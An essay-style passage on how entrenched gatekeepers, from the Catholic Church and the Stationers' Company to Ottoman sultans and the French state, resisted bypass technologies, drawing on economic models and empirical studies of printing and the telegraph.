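# How entrenched institutions resist technologies that strip their gatekeeping role

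## What gatekeepers are and why they resist being bypassed

Anyone who buys a flat in Germany must sign the contract before a notary. The notary checks who the parties are, looks up the property in the land register, reads the contract aloud and explains what it commits each side to. The law sets the notary's fee, which rises with the price of the flat, and the state limits how many notaries may practise. Even if the buyer and seller have already agreed on everything, they cannot complete the sale without a notary.

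A notary in this position is a gatekeeper, a person or institution whose permission or service others must obtain to get something they want. Churches and crowns have controlled access to printed books, banks to interest on small savings, and taxi licence holders to the work of carrying paying passengers. A technology becomes a bypass when it lets people get the same thing without the gatekeeper. The printing press, the telegraph, the money market fund and the ride-hailing app each bypassed a gatekeeper, and AI systems that give legal, medical and religious guidance are now bypassing several professions at once. The incumbent is the institution, firm or profession that holds the gatekeeping position when the new technology arrives, and incumbents have usually resisted being bypassed.

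### Rent and protection

Part of the notary's fee pays for work. The rest is a rent, meaning income or power that comes from controlling the gate. It is the amount the notary earns beyond what they would earn if any competent person could offer the same service. But the notary also provides a real service to the public by catching forged identity cards, undisclosed mortgages and buyers who have misunderstood the contract. Screening out fraud, error or danger in this way is a gatekeeper's protective function.

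Most gatekeepers want both to protect the public and to keep their fees high, and outsiders find it hard to measure how much each motive matters. An incumbent's argument is therefore weak evidence of its motive. A profession that fears for the public will talk about public safety, but so will one that wants to keep its fees high, because no legislature passes a law for the stated purpose of keeping fees high. Often one person has both motives and could not say which is stronger.

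In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle named the resulting alliances "Baptists and bootleggers". His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited because it shut their legal competitors one day a week. The two groups didn't need to meet or even like each other. The Baptists gave politicians an argument they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers had a reason to reward politicians who repeated it. Yandle argued that rules with both kinds of backer tend to pass and to last.

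An incumbent's rent doesn't show that a bypass is safe, just as the bootleggers' profits didn't show that the Baptists were wrong about Sunday drinking. The specific rules an incumbent asks for are a better guide to its motives than its speeches. If notaries wanted only to prevent fraud, they could accept a rule that let any person or program do the work after passing a strict test. A demand that the work stay with notaries, whatever the test results, looks more like an attempt to protect a rent.

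### The means of resistance

Incumbents and the states behind them have relied on a fairly short list of methods, often several at a time:

- Prohibition: the authorities forbid the technology, or forbid the public to use it.
- Licensing: only holders of a permit may use the technology, and the incumbent or the state decides who gets one.
- Closing a chokepoint: the incumbent or the state cuts off an input or channel that the bypass depends on, such as paper, a wire, a bank account or a data feed.
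- Lawsuits: the incumbent asks a court to find that the newcomer is breaking a law written for the old trade.
- Review requirements: a licensed human must check or sign what a machine has done.
- Co-option: the incumbent takes over the new technology, or the state turns the technology's owners into its agents.

A firm can close some chokepoints by itself, and anyone can sue, but prohibition, licensing and review requirements usually need the state. It is puzzling that a ruler would impose them, because the state can tax whatever a new technology adds to the country's income.

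### The political replacement effect

The best-known answer comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Their paper *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002) considers a ruler who lives on taxes and a new technology that raises everyone's output and costs nothing to adopt. A ruler certain of staying in office would welcome the technology, because the same tax rate on a larger output brings in more revenue. But new technology can also draw workers into cities and enrich people outside the old elite, which makes the ruler easier to remove. If the loss of security outweighs the extra revenue, the ruler blocks the technology, even though it would have enriched the whole country.

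Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect, after an idea of Kenneth Arrow's. Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already had.

In principle the winners could buy the ruler off, since the country gains more than the ruler loses. But the payments would fall due after the ruler had lost power, when nobody could force the winners to pay.

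The model puts this into a single inequality. The technology multiplies output by α, a number greater than 1. The ruler's incumbency advantage is μ, the average cost to citizens of replacing a ruler who has adopted the technology. Replacing a ruler who has refused it costs more on average, γμ, where γ is at least 1, because nothing has yet disturbed the old order. So γ measures how far the technology erodes the ruler's position. Citizens also know that any new ruler would adopt, which gives them a reason, worth α − 1, to throw out one who refuses. An adopting ruler survives with probability ½ + μ and a refusing ruler with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1), neither of which can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The ruler blocks when

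α(½ + μ) < ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

Suppose, for illustration, that the technology raises output by a tenth (α = 1.1) and that γ is 2.2. The value of each choice is the chance of survival multiplied by output, with the old output set to 1.

| Incumbency advantage (μ) | Survival if the ruler adopts | Survival if the ruler refuses | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
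| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopt |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.84 | Block |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopt |

A ruler with no advantage faces equally good rivals and could quickly lose power to one of them by refusing a useful technology. When the ruler's advantage, μ, is 0.5, nobody can remove the ruler either way, so the ruler adopts the technology and takes the revenue. Rulers between these extremes block the technology because they have enough power to stop it but could lose that power if they let it in. With these numbers, they block when μ is between about 0.14 and 0.41. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) kept this result in the journal version, where they say that elites block when political competition is limited but their power is still under threat.

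Rulers are more likely to block a technology when office brings them rents that do not grow with technology, such as feudal dues from land, because they then have more to lose by leaving. A foreign threat makes blocking less likely, because a backward country is easier to invade. Suppose, in the example above, that a rival power would overrun the country with probability 20 percent if it refused the technology and 12 percent if it adopted it. For the ruler at μ = 0.2, adopting is then worth 0.77 × 0.88, or about 0.678, and refusing is worth 0.84 × 0.80, or 0.672. The ruler who blocked the technology in peacetime now slightly prefers to adopt it.

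Acemoglu and Robinson apply this argument to the nineteenth century. The Russian court opposed industry and even railways until Russia lost the Crimean War. They quote the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who wrote that officials in Austria-Hungary saw railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Britain's landowners tolerated industry although it reduced the value of their land, which Acemoglu and Robinson attribute to the House of Lords protecting the landowners' political position until the early twentieth century. Prussia's landed nobility, the Junkers, opposed the building of factories in the east because they feared socialism, but accepted it after 1848, when an alliance with the industrialists secured their position. Japan's rulers industrialised under pressure from Europe and the United States.

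The fit is suggestive but does not test the model. Acemoglu and Robinson measure μ only by their own judgement of how secure each elite was, and they made that judgement knowing how each case ended. They also use the Crimean defeat twice, as an outside threat and as a blow to the tsar's standing at home. A model that allows both readings would be hard to disprove from Russia alone.

In his *Nobel Lecture* (2025), Acemoglu separates "economic losers" from "political losers". Economic losers are powerful people whose incomes a new technology would cut and who have no tax through which to collect a share of the gains. Political losers could collect a share while they held power, but they resist because they expect to lose that power. He adds that any sufficiently organised group can try to block a technology, whether or not it controls the state, so his theory of monarchs may also apply to notaries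 or taxi owners. The Luddites, among whom the well-organised handloom weavers were prominent, tried to block textile machines, and the British government crushed them.

The 2002 paper argues that the political motive matters more, because a group that keeps its power can always get a share through taxes. That argument holds for kings and governments, but lawyers, taxi owners and publishers cannot levy taxes. For them, the loss of income is reason enough to resist, and their success depends on whether someone with state power will act for them. Churches fall between the two, since they mostly stand to lose authority. Economists have also modeled particular cases of gatekeeping, including a ruler's revenue under the printing press and doctors' support for and opposition to AI.

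### Measuring what lobbies do

Famous cases make a poor sample, because historians write about the fights and pass over the technologies that nobody opposed. Resistance is also nearly impossible to measure directly, because nobody kept records of lobbying across two centuries. Comparing well-governed countries with badly governed ones would mislead, since the badly governed ones tend to be poorer and less schooled and might adopt any technology late for those reasons.

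Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, compared kinds of technology as well as countries. Some inventions improve so much on the old method that lobbying can't protect it. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from New York to Chicago from ten days to five minutes, and no likely tax or permit requirement would have brought the couriers' customers back. The telephone's advantage over the telegraph was much smaller, a factor of about three averaged over several tasks. A burdensome rule on the telephone could keep customers with the telegraph for years, so telegraph producers had something to gain from lobbying for one.

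The old producers can buy such a rule only if politicians are willing to sell it. In Comin and Hobijn's model, the payment must compensate a politician for the trouble of getting round courts and other checks, and for the risk of being voted out. Both are larger where courts work and elections are real. The old producers also have an advantage because they can lobby before any new producers exist to bid against them. The new producers could instead pay the old ones to stand aside, but Comin and Hobijn think this bargain would be hard to enforce, as the ruler's pension would be.

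Together these assumptions predict slow adoption only when the new technology has a close predecessor and the government is easy to lobby. This separates the effect of lobbying from that of poverty, poor schooling or general misrule, which should hold back telegraphs as well as telephones. If weak institutions hold back telephones more than telegraphs, the most likely cause is lobbying by people with an interest in telegraphs.

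Nineteenth-century China, which had an autocratic court and a working system of water transport, illustrates the logic. Junk owners opposed railways, as did officials who profited from shipping the rice tribute by canal. Opponents blew up bridges, and the authorities refused permits or insisted on Chinese-made parts. At the end of the century China had 829 kilometres of track, while Spain, with about a nineteenth of the area, had thirteen times as much. Spain and Portugal also had undemocratic governments for much of the period, but Comin and Hobijn class both as countries without navigable rivers, where no canal lobby opposed railways. This classification is rough, since boats carried port wine down the Douro throughout the century. Belgium had plenty of canals, but it also had one of the most democratic governments in Europe, and its railways spread fast.

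Their other case is the telephone in Japan, which had caught up with France in telephones per head by the early 1930s. Under the military government of 1932 to 1945, domestic equipment makers lobbied for limits on foreign ownership, improvements stalled, and Japan fell behind France again until 1960. Japan also fought and lost a war in those years, so the lobbying was not the only cause.

For the full test Comin and Hobijn assembled data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries from 1788 to 2001, from spinning machinery and steel furnaces to mobile phones and robots. They used historical studies to decide which technologies had a close predecessor. Then they asked whether four features of government mattered more for those technologies than for the rest. All four did, in the direction the model predicts. Comin and Hobijn (2006), in a draft of the same study, give these extra effects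 on how widely a country used a technology with a close predecessor:

| Feature of government | Extra effect |
|---|---|
| Military regime | −1.00 |
| Freedom of action of the legislature, per point (scale 0 to 3) | −0.32 |
| Democracy, per point (scale up to 10) | +0.13 |
| Effectiveness of the courts, per point (scale up to 10) | +0.07 |

Most of the adoption measures are logarithms, so −1.00 corresponds to about 63 percent lower use, on top of any effect military rule had on technologies without a close rival. The row for legislatures is surprising because a strong, independent legislature is associated with slower adoption, though people usually consider it a mark of good government. Comin and Hobijn argue that such a legislature is also free to act for a lobby.

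They divide 0.46 by 0.9 and attribute about half of the observed variation in the spread of technologies with a close predecessor to lobbies. That share may be too high, because they describe 0.9 as a variance but 0.46 only as a "dispersion". If 0.46 is a standard deviation, it has to be squared first, and the share falls to a little under a quarter. The 2006 draft gives some support to the smaller share, because its whole regression, including income and schooling, explains only 24 percent of the variation, though that regression covers all 20 technologies, not just those with a close predecessor. A quarter would still be a large effect for one cause.

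Some of the four results are stronger than others. The courts measure uses data from 1980 to 1983 to represent two centuries, and its effect loses statistical significance once the calculation allows for correlated errors within a country. Military regimes make up only about 2 percent of the observations on type of government. When Comin and Hobijn relied only on changes within each country over time, the effects of military rule and democracy fell by about half and lost significance, while the effect of the legislature remained significant. It also remained significant, and the other two came close, when they included only technologies whose predecessor needed heavy investment, which leaves few producers and makes them easier to organise. Comin and Hobijn (2009) kept the main conclusion in the version published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*.

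Even so, the design infers lobbying from a pattern in the data rather than observing it, and anything else that slowed only technologies with close rivals would produce the same pattern. The model also assumes that every new technology eventually wins, so it can measure delay but not how often incumbents have stopped a technology permanently. It covers makers of an old product who face a new one, but leaves out rulers who fear for their power, an omission that Comin and Hobijn say may make their estimate too low. Workers and professions defending their own labour are almost entirely missing, because only one of the 20 technologies, industrial robots, counts as labour-saving.

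## Printing: the Catholic Church, the English Crown and the Ottoman sultans

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. Until then scribes had copied almost every European book by hand, so books were expensive and new texts spread slowly. A printing shop could produce hundreds of copies in the months a scribe needed for one or two. By 1480 more than 110 presses were working in Germany, Italy, France, Spain, England and the Low Countries.

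Printing took work from scribes. It also let writers reach readers without the approval of the Catholic Church, which claimed final authority over doctrine and used that claim to raise a good deal of money. Rulers also had an interest in the Church's authority, because the clergy taught subjects to obey and pay taxes.

### The scribes

Scribes had the most obvious reason to resist printing, but a guild isn't needed to explain when the press reached Paris. Two scholars at the Sorbonne set up the city's first press in 1470, one year after the first press in Venice, which became Europe's printing capital. Venice had no publishers' guild and hardly regulated the trade, according to *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano, 2021). *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) gives the familiar account that the Paris scribes' guild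 delayed the press for 20 years, but that is the entire time between Gutenberg's first printing and the first Paris press.

The German historian Uwe Neddermeyer titled an article *Why were there no riots of the scribes?* The timing of the scribes' decline may explain why. The output of handwritten books rose in the decade before Gutenberg and was still high in the first years of printing, according to History of Information, a reference site on the history of media. The Swiss National Museum's *Book Printing in Europe* (2017) reports that print overtook handwriting in 1469, and that German manuscript output between 1470 and 1490 was less than 30 percent of its 1460s level. Scribes therefore had plenty of work while there were only a few printers to stop, and printers were established across Europe by the time the scribes' trade collapsed.

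These figures are approximate. Neddermeyer's 1998 count remains the most ambitious, but critics have faulted its data and methods, as Research Fragments' *Graphing Neddermeyer* (2013) points out.

Some scribes also became printers. Peter Schöffer, who had copied manuscripts in Paris, went to work for Gutenberg and became one of the leading printers in Mainz. Early printers left blank spaces for hand-painted initials, which kept illuminators in work. The best-known protest was *De laude scriptorum* ("In Praise of Scribes"), which Johannes Trithemius, abbot of Sponheim, finished in 1492 and had printed in 1494. Benecchi, in *Edition traduction et commentaire du De laude scriptorum de Jean Trithème*, reads it as a defence of copying by hand more than of the scribes themselves.

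Like the telegraph in Comin and Hobijn's study, the press was so much better than the old method, hand copying, that lobbying could not stop it. The Church had more power than the scribes, but it wanted to control what printers published rather than stop them from printing.

### From edicts to indexes

The Church was an early customer of printers, ordering papal bulls, devotional works and indulgences, which were certificates it sold to the faithful to remit punishment for sin. Its censorship began piecemeal, partly at the request of German bishops. In 1479 Pope Sixtus IV authorised the rector of the University of Cologne to punish people who printed or sold heretical books. Innocent VIII issued the first general papal rules in 1487. In 1501 Alexander VI told bishops and inquisitors to stop forbidden printing in Cologne, Mainz, Trier and Magdeburg. Spain's monarchs went further in 1502 and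 required a permit, usually from a bishop, to print or import any book.

Martin Luther's attack on indulgences in 1517 showed how little this had achieved. Pope Leo X condemned Luther's errors in 1520, and a year later Emperor Charles V banned reading or owning his works. At the peak, around 60 percent of all books printed in the German cities that turned Protestant were by authors whom the Church would later forbid.

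The authorities could not keep up with this by condemning one author at a time, so they began to publish lists. From 1521, Charles V had the titles of forbidden books posted in public in the Low Countries. The University of Paris issued the first formal index of forbidden books in 1544, and its 1556 edition contained more than 500 condemnations. The University of Louvain followed in 1546. In 1559 Pope Paul IV published the first Roman Index, which condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion and were included because their authors had left the Catholic faith.

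Printers and booksellers protested that the list was too strict. A papal commission replaced it in 1564, after the Council of Trent had failed to agree on a revision, and added ten general rules about what to forbid and how to supervise printers. The rules also let censors act against books not yet written.

The pope had no police outside his own territories, so he depended on local rulers to enforce the Index. Portugal, Bavaria and what is now Belgium adopted the ten rules of 1564 by royal or princely edict, while France and most of Germany refused them. Spain adopted the rules but kept its own list of banned books under its own Inquisition.

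### What the indexes achieved

Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, tested whether printers obeyed. They matched the names of 2,118 forbidden authors with a catalogue of about 710,000 editions published up to 1650, and found that forbidden authors had written 13.5 percent of the editions. They recorded whether any printer in each city published each author in each decade. Then they compared how this changed for forbidden and permitted authors after an index came out, in cities within 500 kilometres of the place that issued it. A general boom or slump in printing would affect both groups and cancel out.

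Before the Paris index of 1544, an author it would forbid had a 2.3 percent chance of being printed in a given city in a given decade. The index lowered that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or about 65 percent. Becker and colleagues describe this in their introduction as a fall of more than two-thirds in the number of books, but the estimate is of the chance of being printed at all. Their estimate for the number of editions is larger and much less certain. The table shows their results for six indexes, with changes in percentage points.

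| Index | Chance before (percent) | Change overall | Change inside the issuer's territory | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6 | −1.3 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.9 | −1.4 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| Rome, 1559 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Parma, 1580 | 1.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Munich, 1582 | 1.3 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

The overall result for Rome is only weakly significant, and the result for Munich is not significant. The indexes changed little or nothing in Spain and Portugal. Becker and colleagues think the Spanish Inquisition, founded in 1478, had frightened printers away from such authors long before the first Spanish index.

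The Venetian result casts doubt on how much of these falls the indexes caused. Comino and colleagues report that publishers fought the 1549 list and that Venice never enforced it. Yet the share of forbidden authors fell as much around Venice as around Paris, and the fall was visible within the first ten years. Venice had started to prosecute heresy in 1547, which may explain part of the fall. But the share also began to fall around 1550 in Protestant cities, whose printers had no reason to obey a Catholic list. The first generation of reformers was dying, and demand for their books may have been weakening everywhere. Becker and colleagues allowed for the age of an author's work and got nearly the same results, so weaker demand is unlikely to account for the whole fall, but 65 percent is still best read as an upper estimate.

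Some of the lost printing moved elsewhere. The Paris indexes drove business from the city's printers to Lyon and other provincial towns where the Paris theologians could not enforce their rules, and some to Holland. After 1564 the average edition of Luther appeared about 75 kilometres further north than before.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether censorship harmed cities. Among 1,240 towns in the Holy Roman Empire, those that printed more forbidden books attracted more people who later earned an entry in a German biographical dictionary. The link is faint, at about one extra famous arrival for every 800 forbidden editions, and causation could run the other way, since famous people write books. They also report that cities grew faster if their share of forbidden books rose after 1550. However, the formula in their paper subtracts the later share from the earlier one, which, taken literally,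 means that cities grew faster if that share fell. This may be a misprint, but the growth result is weak evidence until someone settles the question.

Comino and colleagues follow firms in Venice instead of authors. Venice printed almost half of Europe's books, and until 1547 it ignored the pope's complaints because it had friends in England and among Germany's Protestant princes. That year Henry VIII died and Charles V defeated the princes. Venice, which also feared the Ottomans, now needed the pope's goodwill, so it set up a heresy tribunal of three clerics and three nobles. Unlike in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the foreign threat worked against the new technology, because Venice needed the pope's support and he wanted censorship.

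Comino and colleagues compared 27 family firms that published both before 1540 and after 1575. They classed 18 as exposed because a larger share of their pre-1547 output later appeared on an index of banned books, though that share averaged only about 3 percent. The two groups' output followed similar trends until 1559, when Venice enforced the Roman Index. After that, the exposed firms published 6.7 fewer editions a year than if they had kept their earlier lead over the others, a relative fall of 51 percent.

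Part of that gap came from the other firms' growth. To separate the two effects, Comino and colleagues compared both groups with 20 German and Swiss publishers whom the Index hardly affected. Relative to these publishers, the exposed Venetians lost about three editions a year and their less exposed rivals gained about three. The exposed firms published about 6.4 editions a year, roughly a third fewer than they would have without the Index. Their rivals profited from it much as Yandle's bootleggers did from the Sunday ban, although Venice's publishers had opposed the early lists.

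The forbidden books alone would explain a much smaller fall than a third. Exposed firms turned away from Italian-language literature and became less willing to publish living authors, even those no index had named. They also took on fewer writers who were new to Venice. The 1564 rules encouraged this caution because they banned obscene books without defining obscenity, and a book awaiting correction could stay off sale for months or years.

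One weakness of the study is that the firms with the most forbidden books did not lose more than those with a moderate number. When Comino and colleagues replaced the two groups with each firm's exact share of forbidden books, the effect disappeared. They suggest that inquisitors did not match penalties to the offence, so any exposure was dangerous. But the comparison group had only nine firms, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

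Blasutto and de la Croix (2022), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, collected the publications of professors and academy members in Italy from 1400 to 1750. Until about 1540, the typical published Italian scholar produced as much as the typical European one, but then fell increasingly behind.

Italy also grew poorer in these centuries, so Blasutto and de la Croix built a model to separate the effect of censorship from that of economic decline. In the model, each generation draws its ideas from the books the previous one left, and printers choose between conformist and revolutionary books. Censorship removes some revolutionary books, which leaves the next generation fewer of their ideas to build on and makes conformist work more attractive. Suppressing 19 percent of revolutionary books was enough to cut the share of nonconformist authors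 from 51 percent in 1470–1550 to 24 percent in 1680–1750.

They conclude that censorship lowered the average logarithm of publications per scholar by 34 percent, and that half of this came from talented people moving into safe subjects. The loss in actual works is larger, because a 34 percent cut in the logarithm takes a scholar from 20 publications to about seven. Falling incomes explain only about another 9 percent. These figures come from a simulation and depend on printers and scholars having behaved as the model assumes. The direction agrees with the evidence from Venice, where publishers also avoided far more than the censors had listed.

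Roman influence over the Venetian press faded in the seventeenth century, and forbidden books began to circulate there again.

### The Stationers' Company

English rulers controlled printing through the printers' own guild. William Caxton had opened the country's first press at Westminster in 1476, and by the 1550s both Protestant and Catholic governments had issued proclamations against hostile pamphlets without stopping them. In 1557 Queen Mary and King Philip granted a royal charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade. After that, only members of the Company and people with a royal permit could print in England. The Company's officers could search the premises of any printer or bookseller, seize and burn illegal books, and imprison offenders.

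The English state co-opted the press through the Stationers' Company. The Stationers resisted printing by others, but the dates don't support Coşgel and colleagues' claim that they were among the groups that resisted and delayed the press itself. The Company received its powers 81 years after Caxton's first press, and many of its members made their living by printing.

The Crown and the Stationers' Company each gained something they could not easily have obtained alone. The Company knew who owned presses and type, so the Crown could police printing cheaply through it. Members profited from a monopoly, since a Stationer who entered a title in the Company's register acquired the sole right to print it, and nobody outside the Company could legally compete. But the Company had more reason to pursue piracy than sedition, because a pirated psalm book took money from a member, while a seditious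 pamphlet hurt only the government and might sell well.

The Crown kept tightening its rules on printing. In 1586 the Star Chamber, a royal court, confined printing to London, Oxford and Cambridge and barred publication without approval from the archbishop of Canterbury or the bishop of London. In 1637 it limited the number of master printers to 20, not counting the royal and university printers.

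When Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, the controls on printing collapsed. George Thomason, a London bookseller, collected more than 22,000 pamphlets, news sheets and books over the next two decades. In 1643 the Stationers petitioned Parliament to restore order, arguing that unregulated printing endangered religion and the state, as well as their own property. Parliament, by then at war with the king, brought licensing back within months. John Milton attacked the new rules in *Areopagitica* (1644), and at the end he accused monopolists in the book trade of helping to bring them about.

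After the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 wrote the old arrangement into law, but Parliament had to renew it from time to time. In 1695 the House of Commons let it lapse. The objections, some of which the philosopher John Locke had helped to supply, were mostly practical, and few members argued for a free press on principle. The strongest objection was to the Stationers' monopoly, whose profits had kept them loyal in policing the press but which made editions of classical authors expensive and bad. Critics also complained that the searches were oppressive and that the customs rules left imported books to rot in port.

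Printers soon set up in provincial towns, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. The government kept some control by prosecuting authors and printers for seditious libel after publication and, from 1712, by taxing newspapers. The Stationers lobbied for years for a new law to protect their titles, and the Statute of Anne (1710) gave them a limited version. It granted authors a 14-year copyright, which they could renew once and sell to a publisher. The statute thus preserved the old system's useful protection against pirated editions without letting a guild control who could print.

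### The Ottoman sultans and the revenue model

Jewish printers in Istanbul were using Hebrew type by 1493, and Armenians had a press there in the 1560s. Turkish was then written in Arabic letters, and the city had no lasting press for it until İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam, received the sultan's permission in 1727. His first book came out in 1729. The empire had adopted firearms within decades, and Coşgel and colleagues set out to explain with one model why it accepted firearms so much faster than printing in Turkish.

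As in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the ruler lives on taxes and the technology raises output. Here, though, it can also change how much of that output the ruler is able to collect, because people pay more willingly when they believe in the ruler's right to tax them. Revenue is proportional to

θ·e^(γθ).

Theta (θ) stands for how productively people may use the technology. A value of 1 means no use, and output rises in proportion to θ up to the best possible use. Gamma (γ) measures how this use affects the ruler's legitimacy. Wider use increases the share of output that the ruler can collect if γ is positive and reduces it if γ is negative.

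When γ is negative, freer use raises output but shrinks the ruler's share. Revenue rises until θ reaches −1/γ, then falls. The ruler therefore allows every use if −1/γ is above the best possible use, bans the technology if −1/γ is below 1, and permits only some uses if it is in between. Suppose the best use is θ = 4.

| γ | Revenue under a ban (θ = 1) | Revenue with a limit at θ = 2 | Revenue under freedom (θ = 4) | Ruler's choice |
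|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.905 | 1.637 | 2.681 | Freedom |
| −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.736 | 0.541 | Limit at θ = 2 |
| −1.2 | 0.301 | 0.181 | 0.033 | Ban |

In the middle row, full freedom would quadruple output but leave the ruler poorer than a ban would. This differs from the political replacement effect because the ruler here fears getting a smaller share of taxes, not losing the throne.

Coşgel and colleagues argue that γ was strongly negative for printing in the Ottoman Empire because the sultans depended on the ulema, the Islamic religious scholars. The ulema taught their pupils by word of mouth and used their standing to support the sultan. In the sixteenth century, for example, the chief jurist Ebussuud ruled that a tithe could lawfully be as much as half, rather than a tenth. Cheap books might have let people learn without the ulema. European kings had less to fear, because universities,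 cities and national monarchies had already made them less dependent on the Church. Guns had a positive γ because they made the soldiers who helped collect taxes more effective.

In this account, the 1727 permission to print came after the ulema had lost much of their standing. A few families had taken over the top posts, and five of them supplied 12 of the 42 chief jurists of the seventeenth century. The sultans were also relying more on provincial notables.

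All this assumes that the sultans had forbidden printing in Arabic letters. Many histories say that Bayezid II did so in the 1480s and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. According to Blair (2023), *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz 2017) traced the story through its footnotes to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, a traveller who knew no Arabic and offered no evidence. Of the decrees on printing from before the nineteenth century that historians had cited, Schwartz found only two that survive, and neither was a ban. One, from 1588, ordered officials to protect two Italian merchants who were importing books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. The other was Müteferrika's permit.

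Coşgel and colleagues concede that nobody has authenticated the early decrees, but maintain that some severe restriction existed. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, agrees that there was "a ban in practical effect". The absence of the decrees is weak evidence against a ban, because the Ottoman archives are said to hold no edicts from before 1553. The sixteenth-century French traveller Nicolas de Nicolay reported that Jewish printers in the empire were not allowed to print Turkish or Arabic. The permit of 1727 also describes printing as a bride who will be unveiled and "will not again be hidden", which sounds like the end of a prohibition.

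Other evidence suggests there was no ban. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner and spoke their language, denied that one existed. He wrote that the Turks avoided printing because they did not want to deprive 90,000 copyists in Istanbul of their living. The number is hard to believe for a single city, but protecting copyists would be a motive unrelated to the sultan's legitimacy. According to *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025), a Christian clergyman, Athanasios Dabbās, printed religious texts in Arabic in Aleppo from 1706 to 1711, well before Müteferrika's permit. A general ban on Arabic type would have covered his press too. Müteferrika also had reason to want the permit's language to be impressive, since he printed it in his first book as an advertisement.

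Output after 1727 is perhaps the most useful evidence, because it should have jumped once the ban ended if the ban had been holding back strong demand. Istanbul's Turkish presses produced only 33 books in the rest of the century. The permit excluded Islamic law, theology, commentary on the Koran and the sayings of the Prophet, so printers could not serve what may have been their largest market. But even in the 1830s, three decades after that restriction ended, only 22 percent of the books printed were religious works. Printing may have started late because readers were few and books expensive, and Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* adds the difficulty of setting Arabic type as a possible cause. These explanations do not require a hostile ruler.

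The ulema's behaviour is a further problem for the model. The chief jurist approved Müteferrika's press on condition that educated people check the proofs, and the sultan's permit named three judges and the head of a dervish lodge to do it. This gave the supposed losers a place in the new trade. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that senior ulema revived the press after Müteferrika's death and that one of them became the first director of the reorganised state press in 1831. Calligraphers also found work there, and they complained about foreigners taking jobs at the press rather than about the press itself.

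Besides keeping scholars employed, the checking helped catch errors in type, which, unlike a scribe's error, would spoil every copy. Pearse cites the historian Kemal Karpat's remark that entrepreneurs rushed out defective copies of the Koran for profit once printing of it began.

The case for a total ban, the bottom row of the table, is therefore weak. The middle row fits the documents better, because the permit of 1727 allowed profitable secular books, excluded the subjects on which the ulema's authority rested and put scholars in charge of the proofs. The fit is still loose, because Müteferrika's own petition had left out the religious subjects, so the sultan may never have had to refuse them. Nobody can observe γ either, so Coşgel and colleagues infer it from how much a ruler depended on the clergy, with the same benefit of hindsight as Acemoglu and Robinson. The model remains a sound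 account of why a ruler might limit a technology that would enrich the country. The Ottoman record shows such a limit after 1727, but it does not show that the sultans were the ones holding printing back in the centuries before.

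## The telegraph: the French state and the Chicago Board of Trade

The telegraph carried news faster than a horse, so whoever controlled it could learn of a revolt or a change in prices before anyone else. The French state had that advantage and made it a crime for others to send signals without permission. The Chicago Board of Trade, a grain exchange, owned no telegraph network, so it fought being bypassed by claiming ownership of the prices sent over other companies' wires.

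### The optical telegraph

France had a national telegraph decades before it had an electric one. Claude Chappe opened the first line, from Paris to Lille, in 1794. Stations stood on hills, towers and church belfries, usually 8 to 10 kilometres apart. Each had three jointed arms, which an operator turned with handles and pulleys. The operator at the next station read the arms' position through a telescope and copied it for the station after that. By the 1840s the network had more than 530 stations and almost 5,000 kilometres of line, according to *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (Field, 1994). The post took three days from Paris to Lyon, while a signal could arrive within hours if there was no fog.

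The arms had 92 positions that carried text. Two signals in a row gave a page and a line in a codebook of 92 pages with 92 entries each, so a pair could send any of 8,464 words and phrases. Only the telegraph directors in the main cities had the codebook, so although anyone could watch the arms move, even the operators didn't know what they were sending.

The state allowed only senior officials, chiefly the prefects who governed the departments, to use the system. But Hauber explains in *Komplott und Kommunikation* that no law gave the state a monopoly. It had the only network because nobody else had built one. Chappe's family ran the telegraph under the Interior Ministry's supervision until the revolution of 1830, after which the ministry ran it directly.

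In the early 1830s a businessman, Alexandre Ferrier, tried to set up a private telegraph line between Paris and Rouen. From 1834 to 1836, according to the Musée de La Poste, France's postal museum, bankers bribed operators on the state's Paris–Bordeaux line to pass on messages that helped them speculate on the stock market. The operators needed only an agreed signal, not the codebook. The bankers could trade on price movements before the post brought the news to everyone else. The government found it had no law under which to punish them.

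### The law of 1837

The law that followed punished anyone who sent signals from one place to another without authorisation, "by telegraphic machines or by any other means". It set a penalty of a month to a year in prison and a fine of 1,000 to 10,000 francs, and it required the court to order the equipment destroyed. The Strasbourg lawyer Mayer printed the law in *Notice sur la télégraphie électrique en général* (1851).

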